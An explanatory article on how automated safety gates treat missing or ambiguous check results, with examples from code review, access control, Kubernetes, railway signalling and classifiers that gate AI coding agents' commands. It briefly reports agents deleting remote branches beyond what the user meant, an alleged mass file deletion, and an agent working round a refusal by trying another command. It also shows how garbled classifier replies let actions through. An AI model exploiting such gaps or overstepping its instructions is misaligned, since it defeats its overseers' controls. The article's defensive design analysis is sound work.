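# Blocking-only and required-to-pass conditions in automated safety gates

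## Gates, checks and the two ways they go wrong

An automated safety gate decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The action can be a software release, a train moving onto the next stretch of track, or a command that an AI system is about to run on someone's computer. The gate bases its decision on one or more checks, each of which is a single test of the action. A check returns pass or fail, or gives no answer because it crashed, timed out or was inconclusive.

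Designers build gates on two different rules. A required-to-pass condition lets the action proceed only if the check returns pass, while a blocking-only condition lets it proceed unless the check returns fail. The two rules give different decisions only when the check returns neither. The choice of rule also determines whether the people who want the action to go ahead or the people who want to stop it must produce evidence first.

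Software teams use gates every day. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a project's owner can protect its main body of code and require certain automated tests to pass. Collaborators then cannot merge a change until those tests pass, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Microsoft's tool for releasing software has a feature called Approvals and Gates, which can query other automated systems to check whether set conditions hold at each stage of a release.

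Gates for AI agents are newer. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by issuing a series of commands, or "tool calls". The gate sits between the model's proposed command and the computer that would execute it. In August 2026 such a gate became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had previously asked the user to approve its commands. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a classifier now evaluates the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful.

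### Before the action or after it

A gate can run exactly the same test as an alarm or a log, but it differs in when it acts and in its power to stop something. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, makes this distinction for computer networks. A detection system monitors events for signs of trouble, and a prevention system can also try to stop the incident. Administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert, so the same test can change from an alarm to a gate or back.

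*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out that when an agent has no gate, a wrong tool call becomes visible only after execution, in the logs or in checks on the output. By then it may be too late. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code had destroyed a developer's work at that speed. If the report is right, more than 450 files were deleted each second, too fast for anyone reading a log to step in, although the developer could still have used the log afterward to see what to restore.

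When a gate wrongly flags a harmless command, it stops work, whereas the same mistake in a log only takes someone a few minutes to read. How much work stops depends on what the gate is designed to do when it blocks a call. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the agent's whole run. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) replaces the blocked call with a message prompting the agent to reconsider, and the run continues. *Beyond the Black Box* proposes a third outcome between allowing and blocking, in which the action is sent for review.

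### From evidence to a score, and from a score to a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a program for tracking versions of code, a branch is a named line of work. Local branches are on the user's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that a team may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued the command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

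Anthropic describes that deletion as irreversible and destructive. However, according to Git's manual page *Remote Branches*, the command removes the server's pointer to the branch, and the server generally keeps the data until a routine clean-up, so recovery before then is often easy. The damage therefore depends a good deal on how soon somebody notices. The deletion is a useful example because it is neither trivial nor catastrophic, and reasonable people could disagree about how hard a gate should try to stop it.

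Suppose the delete command is behind a gate with one check, which scores the danger of the proposed deletion from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The check needs evidence, such as the user's request, the exact command, the branch names and perhaps the date anyone last worked on them. Designers choose what evidence the check receives, and that choice limits what it can get right. For example, a check that received only the command would give the deletion the same score whether or not the user had asked for it. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed call, but none of the agent's own reasoning.

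To turn a score into a verdict, the designer picks a threshold, which is the score at which the verdict changes. In the branch example, the check returns fail for a score at or above the threshold and pass for a score below it. If the proposed deletion scores 0.7, it passes with a threshold of 0.8 and fails with a threshold of 0.6, on the same evidence. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a machine learning lesson, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter sends both to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95.

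The score estimates how dangerous an action is, but the evidence alone doesn't determine the threshold, which is a choice about how much estimated danger to tolerate. Google warns against using 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one of the two classes is rare, and both conditions are common at safety gates.

Many checks have no numeric threshold. By default, GitHub blocks the deletion of a branch that its owner has marked as protected, without estimating how dangerous the deletion would be. Other checks ask a language model to answer only "allow" or "block", and the wording of the instructions acts like a threshold. Anthropic tells the first stage of its classifier to "err on the side of blocking", which has the same effect as lowering a numeric danger threshold.

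Separating the check's verdict from the gate's decision also helps, because the same verdict can lead to different decisions under different rules. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes a related distinction in its formal account of gates that decide whether an agent has finished its work. It defines the gate as a role and a checker as one kind of program that can fill it. The paper's gate returns one of three verdicts, which are that the condition holds, that it does not hold, or that the gate could not determine which.

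### False blocks and misses

A gate can go wrong in two ways. A false block occurs when the gate stops an acceptable action, such as an agent deleting remote branches that the user wanted deleted and the team had merged months earlier. A miss occurs when the gate allows an unacceptable action, such as an agent deleting the remote branches when the user meant the local ones.

The table gives invented counts for 1,000 proposed deletions. The check answered every time, so the counts would be the same under either rule.

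| | Acceptable deletions | Unacceptable deletions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops the action | 19 (false blocks) | 40 | 59 |
| Gate admits the action | 931 | 10 (misses) | 941 |
| All | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The false block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the gate admits, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Each rate uses only one column of the table. People easily confuse the false block rate with the share of stops that are wrong, which uses the top row and is 19 out of 59, or about a third.

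Anthropic reports the same two quantities as a false positive rate (the fraction of benign actions that its classifier blocks) and a false negative rate (the fraction of dangerous actions that it lets through). But "false positive" means a wrongful stop when the check looks for danger and a wrongful admission when it looks for proof of safety. "False block" and "miss" mean the same thing under both rules because they describe what happened to the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues' terms, "false reject" and "false accept", are similarly consistent. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of defences for tool-using agents, has a category of "benign false blocks", but it counts whole episodes in which the defence stopped an authorised call and never approved it, so its totals are not rates per action.

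Filling in such a table takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which actions were acceptable. In the branch example, that depends on what the user intended. *TACT-Bench* shows that a block in an otherwise harmless episode is not always an error, since the agent may have proposed something nobody authorised, or the call may go through once the user confirms it. A gate that holds the branch deletion until the user says "yes, the remote ones too" has arguably worked correctly, but a hasty count would record a false block.

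Neither rate means much alone. A gate that stops every deletion has a miss rate of zero but also stops all 950 acceptable ones, and a gate that admits everything has a false block rate of zero but lets through all 50 bad ones. Neither gate has to examine any branches, so the claim that a gate "caught every dangerous action" is uninformative without the number of harmless actions it stopped. For *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of learned guardrails for coding agents, reviewers recorded both the abnormal actions the guardrails prevented and the harmless work that went undone because of them, so they could tell real improvement from blanket refusal.

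Merging the two errors into one accuracy figure does not help much, because a gate can score well without blocking anything. The gate in the table decides correctly in 971 cases out of 1,000, while the gate that admits everything decides correctly in 950.

### What the threshold moves

Between those two extremes, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose the counts in the table come from a threshold of 0.8, and the designer lowers it to 0.5. The check now fails more deletions of both kinds, and the gate might stop 46 of the 50 unacceptable ones and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. The miss rate would then fall from 20% to 8%, and the false block rate would rise from 2% to 10%.

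That prevented six more bad deletions but caused 76 more wrongful stops. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the counts. Most teams would accept it if they lost two days of work to each bad deletion and the user could clear a wrongful stop with one click. They probably would not if the server could restore a deleted branch in a minute and each stop killed a long unattended run.

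Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors, because it only changes the cut-off on a fixed set of scores. Reducing both requires a better check, one that scores harmful actions high and harmless ones low with less overlap. Medicine has the same difficulty with its cut-offs, the test scores that separate positive from negative results. No test is entirely accurate, as *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs* notes, and anyone who uses a cut-off has to consider both the people it misses and the people it wrongly labels.

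### The base rate

The number of mistakes the two rates produce depends on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are actually unacceptable. In the table, the base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

Suppose the agent improves, so that only one proposed deletion in 200 is unacceptable (a base rate of 0.5%), while the check, the threshold and both error rates stay as they were in the table. Out of 10,000 proposals, 50 are unacceptable, and the gate still misses 20% of them, so it blocks 40. It also wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,950 acceptable proposals, which is 199. Five out of six of its 239 blocks are therefore mistakes, compared with one in three at the old base rate. A user who sees the gate only when it blocks something would conclude that it had become much worse, although the gate has not changed.

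Writers on medical tests, who call the base rate prevalence, have long explained this effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the less sure a doctor can be that a positive result is right, and the surer that a negative one is. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* notes that, however accurate a test is, prevalence determines how many cases it misses and how many healthy people receive treatment they do not need. For the branch gate, the fall in the base rate cuts misses from 10 per thousand proposals to one, while false blocks rise only from 19 per thousand to about 20.

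A low base rate also makes accuracy misleading, because it can favor having no gate at all. At a base rate of 0.5%, a gate that admits everything is right 99.5% of the time, while the working gate, with its 199 false blocks and 10 misses, is right 97.9% of the time.

All of this assumes that the false block rate and the miss rate stay constant when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the equivalent medical measures as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with the population tested. The assumption seems less reliable for coding agents, because a newer model may stop proposing the crude deletions that any check would catch but still propose subtler ones, such as deleting an old branch that holds the only copy of a colleague's work. The base rate would then fall while the miss rate rose.

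## The two kinds of condition, defined

A check can pass, fail or give no answer. "No answer" covers crashes, timeouts, inconclusive results, refusals, skipped runs and missing data. A required-to-pass condition lets the action proceed if the check passes and blocks it otherwise. A blocking-only condition lets the action proceed if the check passes or gives no answer, and blocks it if the check fails.

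| Check returns | Required-to-pass | Blocking-only |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Fail | Stops | Stops |
| No answer | Stops | Proceeds |

Both rules give the same result when the check passes and when it fails, so a tester can't tell them apart using only clearly good and clearly bad actions. The tester has to make the check time out or give it an action it can't evaluate.

If both use the same check, a blocking-only condition lets through every action that a required-to-pass condition does. Switching a gate from required-to-pass to blocking-only therefore cannot add a false block or remove a miss. The switch lets through every action, good or bad, on which the check gave no answer.

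The PostgreSQL database applies the two rules to the same expression in different places. A shop can put a constraint on its product table requiring that price > discounted_price. If someone adds a product with no discounted price, the comparison gives null, the database's value for "unknown", rather than true or false. The constraint accepts the row because it is blocking-only and rejects a row only when the comparison is false. A search for products where price > discounted_price leaves the same row out because it is required-to-pass and returns only rows for which the comparison is true.

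### SAFE and UNSAFE in code

In a program, the choice can come down to one line. Suppose the gate on branch deletions sends each command to a language model and instructs it to reply SAFE or UNSAFE. A programmer could write the gate in either of these ways:

```
# Blocking-only: block if the verdict is UNSAFE
if verdict == "UNSAFE":
    block()
else:
    allow()

# Required-to-pass: block unless the verdict is SAFE
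if verdict == "SAFE":
    allow()
else:
    block()
```

If the model always replies exactly as instructed, the two versions behave identically. But language models sometimes change the capitalization, add punctuation or decline to answer, and the code checks for an exact match.

| Model's reply | Block if UNSAFE | Block unless SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| UNSAFE | Stops | Stops |
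| Unsafe | Proceeds | Stops |
| UNSAFE. | Proceeds | Stops |
| Safe | Proceeds | Stops |
| I can't help with that | Proceeds | Stops |
| (empty) | Proceeds | Stops |

The blocking-only version does worst on "Unsafe" and "UNSAFE.", where the model flagged the danger but lower-case letters or a full stop made the gate miss the warning. The required-to-pass version makes the opposite mistake on "Safe", blocking a deletion the model had approved. Cleaning up the reply before comparing it solves most of this, but a careless clean-up can do more harm than the original fault, because a gate that admits any reply containing the letters SAFE also admits every reply of UNSAFE.

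Published code contains the same ambiguity. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and revise the protective code around another agent. One of its simplified examples blocks explicitly prohibited operations, allows read-only and routine ones, and sends the rest to a second model that must reply SAFE or UNSAFE. The code blocks the action if the reply equals UNSAFE. Otherwise, a final line allows the action, under the comment "Execute only after rule-based and semantic checks pass." The comment describes a required-to-pass condition, but the code is blocking-only, so a garbled reply would let the action run. The full program may validate the reply somewhere that the simplified version leaves out. But a reviewer who relied on the comment would misunderstand what the gate does.

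Another condition in the same paper is required-to-pass. It blocks any action with side effects unless the agent has looked up the relevant facts since the user's latest message and those facts support the action's key details, such as who will receive a payment.

### The same choice, made with a threshold

The two rules can also differ when the check works perfectly, if it can return "undecided". Suppose the branch check returns "pass" for danger scores below 0.3, "fail" for scores of 0.8 or higher, and "undecided" for scores in between. A required-to-pass gate then stops every deletion that scores 0.3 or higher, while a blocking-only gate stops only those that score 0.8 or higher.

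A designer can build the same two gates without an undecided verdict by setting a single threshold at either 0.8 or 0.3. At 0.8 the gate stops a deletion only on strong evidence of danger, and at 0.3 it allows one only on strong evidence of safety. The label on the condition is therefore a poor guide to how strict a gate is unless the threshold is also known. A blocking-only condition with a threshold of 0.1 stops more deletions than a required-to-pass condition with a threshold of 0.8, as long as the check keeps answering.

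Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for safety, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Xiong and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, so even a gate that blocks only on "unsafe" would stop the doubtful cases.

For a numeric score, "block if the score is at least 0.8" and "allow only if the score is below 0.8" are the same rule. They give different results when the score is NaN ("not a number"), a special value that most programming languages have for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value comes out false, so the "block if" rule allows the action and the "allow only if" rule blocks it.

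### The pair in an access-control standard

Access control governs who may read or change what in a computer system, and its engineers have had names for both rules for years. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, divides the work between two programs. A decision point evaluates the policies that bear on a request, and an enforcement point then grants or refuses access. Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), the decision point returns one of four values:

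- Permit.
- Deny.
- Indeterminate, when it cannot reach a decision, for example because of a missing fact or a syntax error in the policy.
- NotApplicable, when it has no policy that covers the request.

XACML thus has two kinds of "no answer", one for a check that was run but could not reach a decision and one for a check that did not apply to the request.

A "deny-biased" enforcement point grants access on Permit and refuses on everything else, which makes it required-to-pass. A "permit-biased" one refuses on Deny and grants access on everything else, which makes it blocking-only. The standard also includes a "base" version but leaves its behavior on Indeterminate and NotApplicable undefined, so two products that conform to it could make opposite decisions about the same request.

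In *The Logic of XACML*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011) write each decision as a pair of numbers, [deny, permit], where 1 means that the effect applies, 0 that it does not, and ½ that an error left it unsettled. Permit is [0, 1], Deny is [1, 0], NotApplicable is [0, 0], and an error that could have gone either way is [½, ½]. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access if the second number is 1 and refuses otherwise. A permit-biased one refuses if the first number is 1 and grants access otherwise. For NotApplicable and for every kind of error, neither number is 1, so the deny-biased point refuses and the permit-biased point grants access.

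Ramli and colleagues complain that defining a standard in English paragraphs invites misreading, and XACML's text supports their complaint. Its security guidance states that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, yet it cites the section that defines the permit-biased kind. A decision can also include an obligation, which is an extra task such as writing a log entry. Under the standard's definition, a permit-biased point denies access only if it can carry out any obligation attached to the Deny. Read literally, the definition means that a Deny, the equivalent of a fail, might not block access if the program does not understand the attached obligation.

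Policies usually contain several rules, and XACML uses a "combining algorithm" to turn their results into one decision. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does and Deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does and Permit otherwise. With a single rule, deny-unless-permit is a required-to-pass condition and permit-unless-deny is a blocking-only condition. With several rules, the names can mislead, because deny-unless-permit can return Permit even when some rules return Deny.

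| Results of the rules | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny | Deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, Deny | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit, error in a deny rule | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Permit, error in another permit rule | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit, NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Error only | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
| NotApplicable only | Deny | Permit | NotApplicable |

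Under the deny-unless-permit algorithm, a single Permit grants access no matter how many rules return Deny. *Combining algorithms*, from the access-control software vendor Axiomatics, works through a policy whose three rules return Permit, Deny and NotApplicable. Deny-unless-permit grants access in this case, and permit-unless-deny refuses it. An engineer who wanted every check to pass might choose deny-unless-permit because its name sounds strict, but the resulting gate would need only one check to pass.

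Deny-overrides comes closer to what that engineer wanted. It returns Deny if any rule does, and it also accounts for what a broken rule could have returned. When one rule permits and another hits an error, the result is Indeterminate if the broken rule could only have denied, since it might have changed the outcome. If the broken rule could only have permitted, the result is Permit. Deny-overrides does not specify what to do with an Indeterminate result, so it needs a deny-biased enforcement point to block access in that case. Even that combination ignores rules that return NotApplicable.

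### Terms that people confuse with the pair

An allowlist names the actions that may proceed, and a blocklist names those that may not. Either list can be used with either condition, though the lists and conditions closely resemble each other. Axiomatics recommends deny-unless-permit where it is more practical to describe what to permit, and permit-unless-deny where it is more practical to describe what to deny. A list is a kind of check, and the condition determines what happens when the lookup gives no answer. Suppose a gate looks up each branch in a blocklist of protected names before allowing its deletion, and the server that stores the list is down. A required-to-pass condition stops the deletion until the gate can confirm that the branch is not on the list, while a blocking-only condition allows the deletion.

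A blocklist lookup can also return a definite but wrong answer, which neither condition prevents. If the list contains "main" and the command refers to the same branch by its full name, "refs/heads/main", a simple comparison finds no match and the check returns pass. OASIS warns about the same problem with web addresses, which have several equivalent forms. It also describes a policy that lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change source code. When the department merges with another whose equivalent staff are called administrative assistants, those staff gain access that nobody meant to give them. Because the check returned an answer in each case, switching the gate to required-to-pass would not have helped.

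"Fail-closed" and "fail-open" describe what a gate does when it breaks. The terms overlap with the two conditions because a crash is one way to get no answer, but a working check can also return an undecided verdict. A gate can also be both required-to-pass and fail-open. For example, it may require a SAFE verdict whenever it runs, while the agent continues without it if the gate's process crashes.

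Some products have a separate setting for what happens when a check cannot run. KEDA, an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, includes a service that validates certain configuration changes before Kubernetes accepts them. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.13 does not block changes by default when the service is unavailable, so an administrator who wants these changes validated every time has to change the setting. The setting does not affect changes that the service has examined and rejected.

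A check is mandatory or advisory depending on whether a fail stops the action. HashiCorp's Sentinel, a tool for enforcing policies on changes to computing infrastructure, has three enforcement levels: advisory, soft-mandatory and hard-mandatory. HashiCorp's *What is Sentinel* explains that these levels allow a policy either to warn about offending behavior or to reject it. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* notes that operators set the level when they deploy a policy, not in the policy's text. When an advisory check returns fail, it produces a warning and the change goes ahead, so it is not a gate condition of either kind. A blocking-only condition is mandatory because a fail stops the action.

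Software teams' usage can also cause confusion, because they usually call a check "blocking" when a change cannot be merged unless the check passes. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, for example, describes a required check that "blocks merging". A "blocking check" in a software pipeline is therefore normally a required-to-pass condition, which is nearly the reverse of a blocking-only one.

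Even there, the label depends on what counts as a pass. GitHub accepts three statuses as successful: success, neutral and skipped. If a whole workflow (a set of automated jobs) does not run because the change touched none of the relevant files, its checks stay "pending" and block the merge. If a condition inside the workflow skips a single job, that job reports success, which allows the merge. A required check can therefore pass without its test having run. CircleCI, another service that runs such tests, planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes but then decided not to report them at all because, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, required checks should have to run and pass before a merge.

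### Hard cases

Kubernetes is a good test of the definitions because it treats missing answers differently in different places. It packages programs in containers and groups the containers into pods. On each machine, a program called the kubelet runs recurring tests of container health, called probes. A readiness probe controls whether the pod receives traffic, and a liveness probe controls whether the kubelet restarts the container. Each run returns Success, Failure or Unknown, where Unknown means the test itself did not work. The table combines Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* with the starting values in the kubelet's source file *worker.go*.

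| Situation | Readiness probe | Liveness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first result | Counts as Failure, so no traffic | Counts as Success, so no restart |
| Unknown | No action, test again | No action, test again |
| No probe defined | Counts as Success | Counts as Success |

At startup, readiness is required-to-pass, since a new container with a readiness probe gets no traffic until the probe succeeds. Later it fits neither definition, because an Unknown result triggers no action. A pod that was receiving traffic continues to receive it, as with a blocking-only condition, while a pod that was not receiving traffic still gets none, as with a required-to-pass condition.

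A liveness probe can be either kind of condition, depending on which action we say it controls. If the action is keeping the container running, the condition is blocking-only, because the container keeps running unless the probe fails, by default three times in a row. If the action is restarting the container, the condition is required-to-pass, because the kubelet restarts it only when the probe has confirmed that something is wrong. Replacing an action with its opposite always swaps the two labels, so they have meaning only once the action has been stated.

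The container in the last row of the table has no probe, so it is more natural to say that it has no condition on it than that Kubernetes treats a missing answer as a pass.

A team can list extra conditions for a pod, called readiness gates, which are required-to-pass. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the pod is ready only if every listed condition is True, and a condition that Kubernetes cannot find defaults to False.

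A missing answer can also turn into a pass before it reaches the gate. If a web-based probe is redirected to a different host, the kubelet does not follow the redirect. It records a warning and treats the probe as successful, although the redirect shows little about the container's health. Similarly, one of Xiong and colleagues' examples hides an agent's riskier tools until the agent has inspected the system, but an inspection that fails or comes back empty still counts. This condition is required-to-pass if the check is whether the agent tried to inspect the system, but it does not ensure that the agent learned anything.

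Rules with exceptions combine both conditions. Take the rule "block deletions of remote branches, except those the user has confirmed", and suppose the gate blocks when it has established that the branch is remote and has not established that the user confirmed. There are two checks here. To classify either one, hold the other's answer fixed, take this one's answer away, and see whether the action still proceeds:

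- The branch is known to be remote, and the gate cannot tell whether the user confirmed. The deletion stops, so the confirmation check is required-to-pass.
- The user has not confirmed, and the gate cannot tell whether the branch is remote. The deletion proceeds, so the remote-branch check is blocking-only.

A permission with a blocked exception, by contrast, can grant access when information is missing. OASIS warns of this with the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. XACML's default settings make this mistake easy to make. Suppose a policy uses deny-overrides to combine a rule that permits access with one that denies it to anyone marked as a credit risk. If the marking is missing, XACML by default treats it as an empty set of values. Nothing in an empty set matches "credit risk", so the deny rule returns NotApplicable and the combined result is Permit.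 Even a deny-biased enforcement point then grants access, because it has received an explicit Permit.

The policy's author can prevent this by setting the MustBePresent option to true for that information. The missing marking then causes an error in the deny rule, and deny-overrides returns Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access on that result, but a permit-biased one would still grant it.

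## When a check breaks or gives no answer

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic railway signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. Within two years he had replaced it with one in which a missing electric current had the opposite effect. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) reprints his explanation for the change. Here the gate is the signal at the entrance to a section of track, the action is a train entering that section, and the check is an electrical circuit that detects whether another train is already there.

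Robinson's first signal used an open circuit, in which no current normally flows. When a train entered the section, its wheels pressed a lever that closed the circuit. Current then ran through a relay, an electrically operated switch, and set the signal to danger. A lever further along the line reset the signal once the train had passed. The condition was blocking-only because the signal showed clear unless a current had set it to danger.

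The railroad was satisfied with the signal, but Robinson looked for its weaknesses. He found that if a wire broke or the battery failed, the signal would show "all clear" even when a train was passing. Nobody could have spotted the fault by looking at the signal, because it also showed clear when the line was empty.

William Robinson's second track circuit, patented in 1872, was a closed circuit, in which current flows all the time. A battery at one end of the section sent current along the rails to a relay at the other end, which held the signal at clear as long as it received current. A train's wheels and axles joined the two rails and gave the current a shorter path, so the relay lost its current and a counterweight pulled the signal to danger. A broken wire or a dead battery also cut off the relay's current, so the signal went to danger in those cases too. *William Robinson and the track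 circuit* (Roma, 2022) describes the reasoning that gravity should move the signal to danger and only the presence of current should allow it to show safety.

| Situation | Open circuit (1870) | Closed circuit (1872) |
|---|---|---|
| Line empty, everything working | Clear | Clear |
| Train enters in the normal way | Danger | Danger |
| Wire broken, line empty | Clear | Danger (false block) |
| Wire broken, train on the line | Clear (miss) | Danger |
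| Train enters from a siding | Clear (miss) | Danger |
| Train splits and leaves its rear half behind | Clear (miss) | Danger |

Robinson changed both how the circuit detected trains and the condition for letting them pass. The open circuit missed the trains in the last two rows because it sensed trains only at its levers. A train from a siding never touched the first lever, and the front half of a split train reset the signal while the rear half was still on the line. The closed circuit was a better check that prevented both misses by detecting any pair of wheels anywhere in the section. Only the rows with the broken wire show the effect of changing the condition from blocking-only to required-to-pass.

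Even a required-to-pass condition did not necessarily cover the whole mechanism. At a fair in Erie in 1872, Robinson demonstrated the closed circuit with a model track under several inches of water. When the model car shorted the rails, the relay released and closed another circuit, which rang a large gong. A break in the rail circuit would also have rung the gong, but a break in the gong's own wires would have silenced it, because that circuit was normally open. Robinson considered this a minor detail and noted that later installations commonly kept the local circuit closed too. It matters more for a safety gate, because a required-to-pass check gives little protection from broken connections if the link between the check and the action is blocking-only.

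### Shutdown systems

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants call the two arrangements de-energize-to-trip and energize-to-trip, where "trip" means to carry out the emergency action. In a de-energize-to-trip design for a furnace's fuel valve, an electromagnet holds the valve open against a spring, and the safety system closes it by cutting the current. A severed cable or a power failure also closes it. In an energize-to-trip design, the valve stays open until the safety system sends a current to close it, so a severed cable leaves the furnace burning with no means of automatic shutdown. If the action being gated is keeping the furnace running, de-energize-to-trip is required-to-pass and energize-to-trip is blocking-only.

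De-energize-to-trip is the usual choice where stopping is safe. Some fire-suppression systems use energize-to-trip because the emergency action is harmful. Carbon dioxide in a concentration that puts out a fire can kill anyone in the room, and water can ruin the equipment it was meant to protect. A discharge also empties the cylinders, leaving the room unprotected until someone refills them. If these systems were de-energize-to-trip, a power cut could set them off in every room at once.

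The drawback is that a broken wire could go unnoticed until there is a fire. Designers reduce that risk by adding backup batteries and monitoring the wiring. The control panel sends a small current, too weak to release the gas, through the release circuit to a resistor at the far end. As in Robinson's closed circuit, a break stops the current, but here the panel responds by sounding a fault alarm to call a technician instead of releasing the gas. A software gate can do the same by letting an action proceed when a check gives no answer and alerting someone immediately.

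### Saltzer and Schroeder's argument

In computing, the best-known argument for required-to-pass conditions is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the relevant page for a course on computer security. One of the paper's eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Their argument has four premises:

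1. A cautious designer should have to justify why someone may use an object, such as a file, and not why they may not.
2. In a large system, the designers will not have thought carefully about every object. If the default is refusal, the neglected objects stay protected.
3. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal. That is safe, and people will quickly detect it.
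4. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to cause a wrongful admission, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

On the same page, in an argument for keeping designs simple, they explain that wrongful admissions go unnoticed because normal use does not usually include attempts to get in by an improper route. Users quickly complain when they cannot open a file they need, but they will probably never find out that they can open one they have no reason to use.

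The last two premises matter most when a check is broken. A required-to-pass gate doesn't necessarily break less often, but under these premises people tend to notice and repair its faults, while a blocking-only gate can stay broken for a long time.

Both premises describe tendencies, and each has exceptions. A wrongful refusal is safe only if the system has a safe state to wait in, which a file server usually has and an aircraft in flight does not. It is quickly detected only if somebody wanted the action and can tell that the refusal was a mistake. An agent working overnight may respond to a refusal by trying a different command, and its user may never learn of the refusal. Wrongful refusals can also become so common that nobody investigates them.

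Premise 4 is weaker where someone actively looks for actions the gate wrongly let through. If a team tests its blocking-only gate with a forbidden action every morning, a breakdown will last a day at most.

### The arithmetic of hidden failure

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for the effect of such tests. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which a check fails without anyone noticing, and let T be the time between tests that would reveal the failure. If the check worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed by a time t afterward is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when that number is small. The chance rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is half of λT:

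average chance that the check is broken when needed ≈ λT/2

The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that each test finds every failure, that repairs take no time, and that the gate is equally likely to need the check at any moment.

Suppose the check on branch deletions can break in two ways. About once every two years it stops returning results, and about once every twenty years it gets stuck on "pass" and approves everything. The team tests it once a month with a deletion it should fail, and nobody reads its error log between tests.

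| | Blocking-only | Required-to-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that stay hidden | Silent or stuck on "pass" | Stuck on "pass" |
| Hidden failures per year (λ) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average chance of being broken when needed (λT/2, T = 1/12 year) | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Failures that stop all deletions | None | One every two years |

Under the required-to-pass condition, a check that gives no answer stops every deletion, so the team notices and repairs it, perhaps within an hour. Under the blocking-only condition, deletions continue and the fault lasts half a month on average. Although both gates use the same check, the blocking-only gate is eleven times as likely to be without a working one.

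The team could close that gap without changing the condition. Testing about every three days, eleven times as often, would bring the blocking-only gate down to 0.2%. An automatic alert whenever the check returned nothing would work even better, because it would reveal silent failures.

Downtime matters more for a check that rarely misses when it works. The branch check in the first section missed 20% of unacceptable deletions, and being broken 2.3% of the time would raise that only to about 22%. For a check that normally misses one in a thousand, the same downtime would raise the miss rate from 0.1% to 2.4%, and nearly all of its misses would happen while it was broken.

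### A check stuck on "pass"

A required-to-pass condition protects against a check that gives no answer. The main objection is that a broken check can also return a false pass. A false pass on the Washington Metro led to a collision that killed nine people on June 22, 2009. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the fault.

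The Metro used a modern form of Robinson's closed circuit. A transmitter sent a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. If the signal arrived at the right strength, a relay closed and the control system treated the section as vacant. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the relay opened. The NTSB calls the underlying design rule the closed-loop principle, under which a system must verify every condition for a permissive state before and throughout that state, so each condition is required to pass continuously.

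Five days before the collision, technicians replaced a component of one track circuit near Fort Totten station and raised its transmitter power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, a stray oscillation in the transmitter's amplifier leaked through the metal equipment racks into the receiver. The oscillation was synchronized with the real coded signal, so the receiver accepted it and the relay stayed closed even when a train was on the section.

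The circuit missed almost every train for the next five days. The control system sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, so each undetected train's permitted speed dropped to zero as it entered the section. Most trains coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again. On June 22, one train entered at only about 25 mph and stopped with its full length inside the faulty section. The control system then commanded the train behind it to travel at 55 mph. The second driver applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

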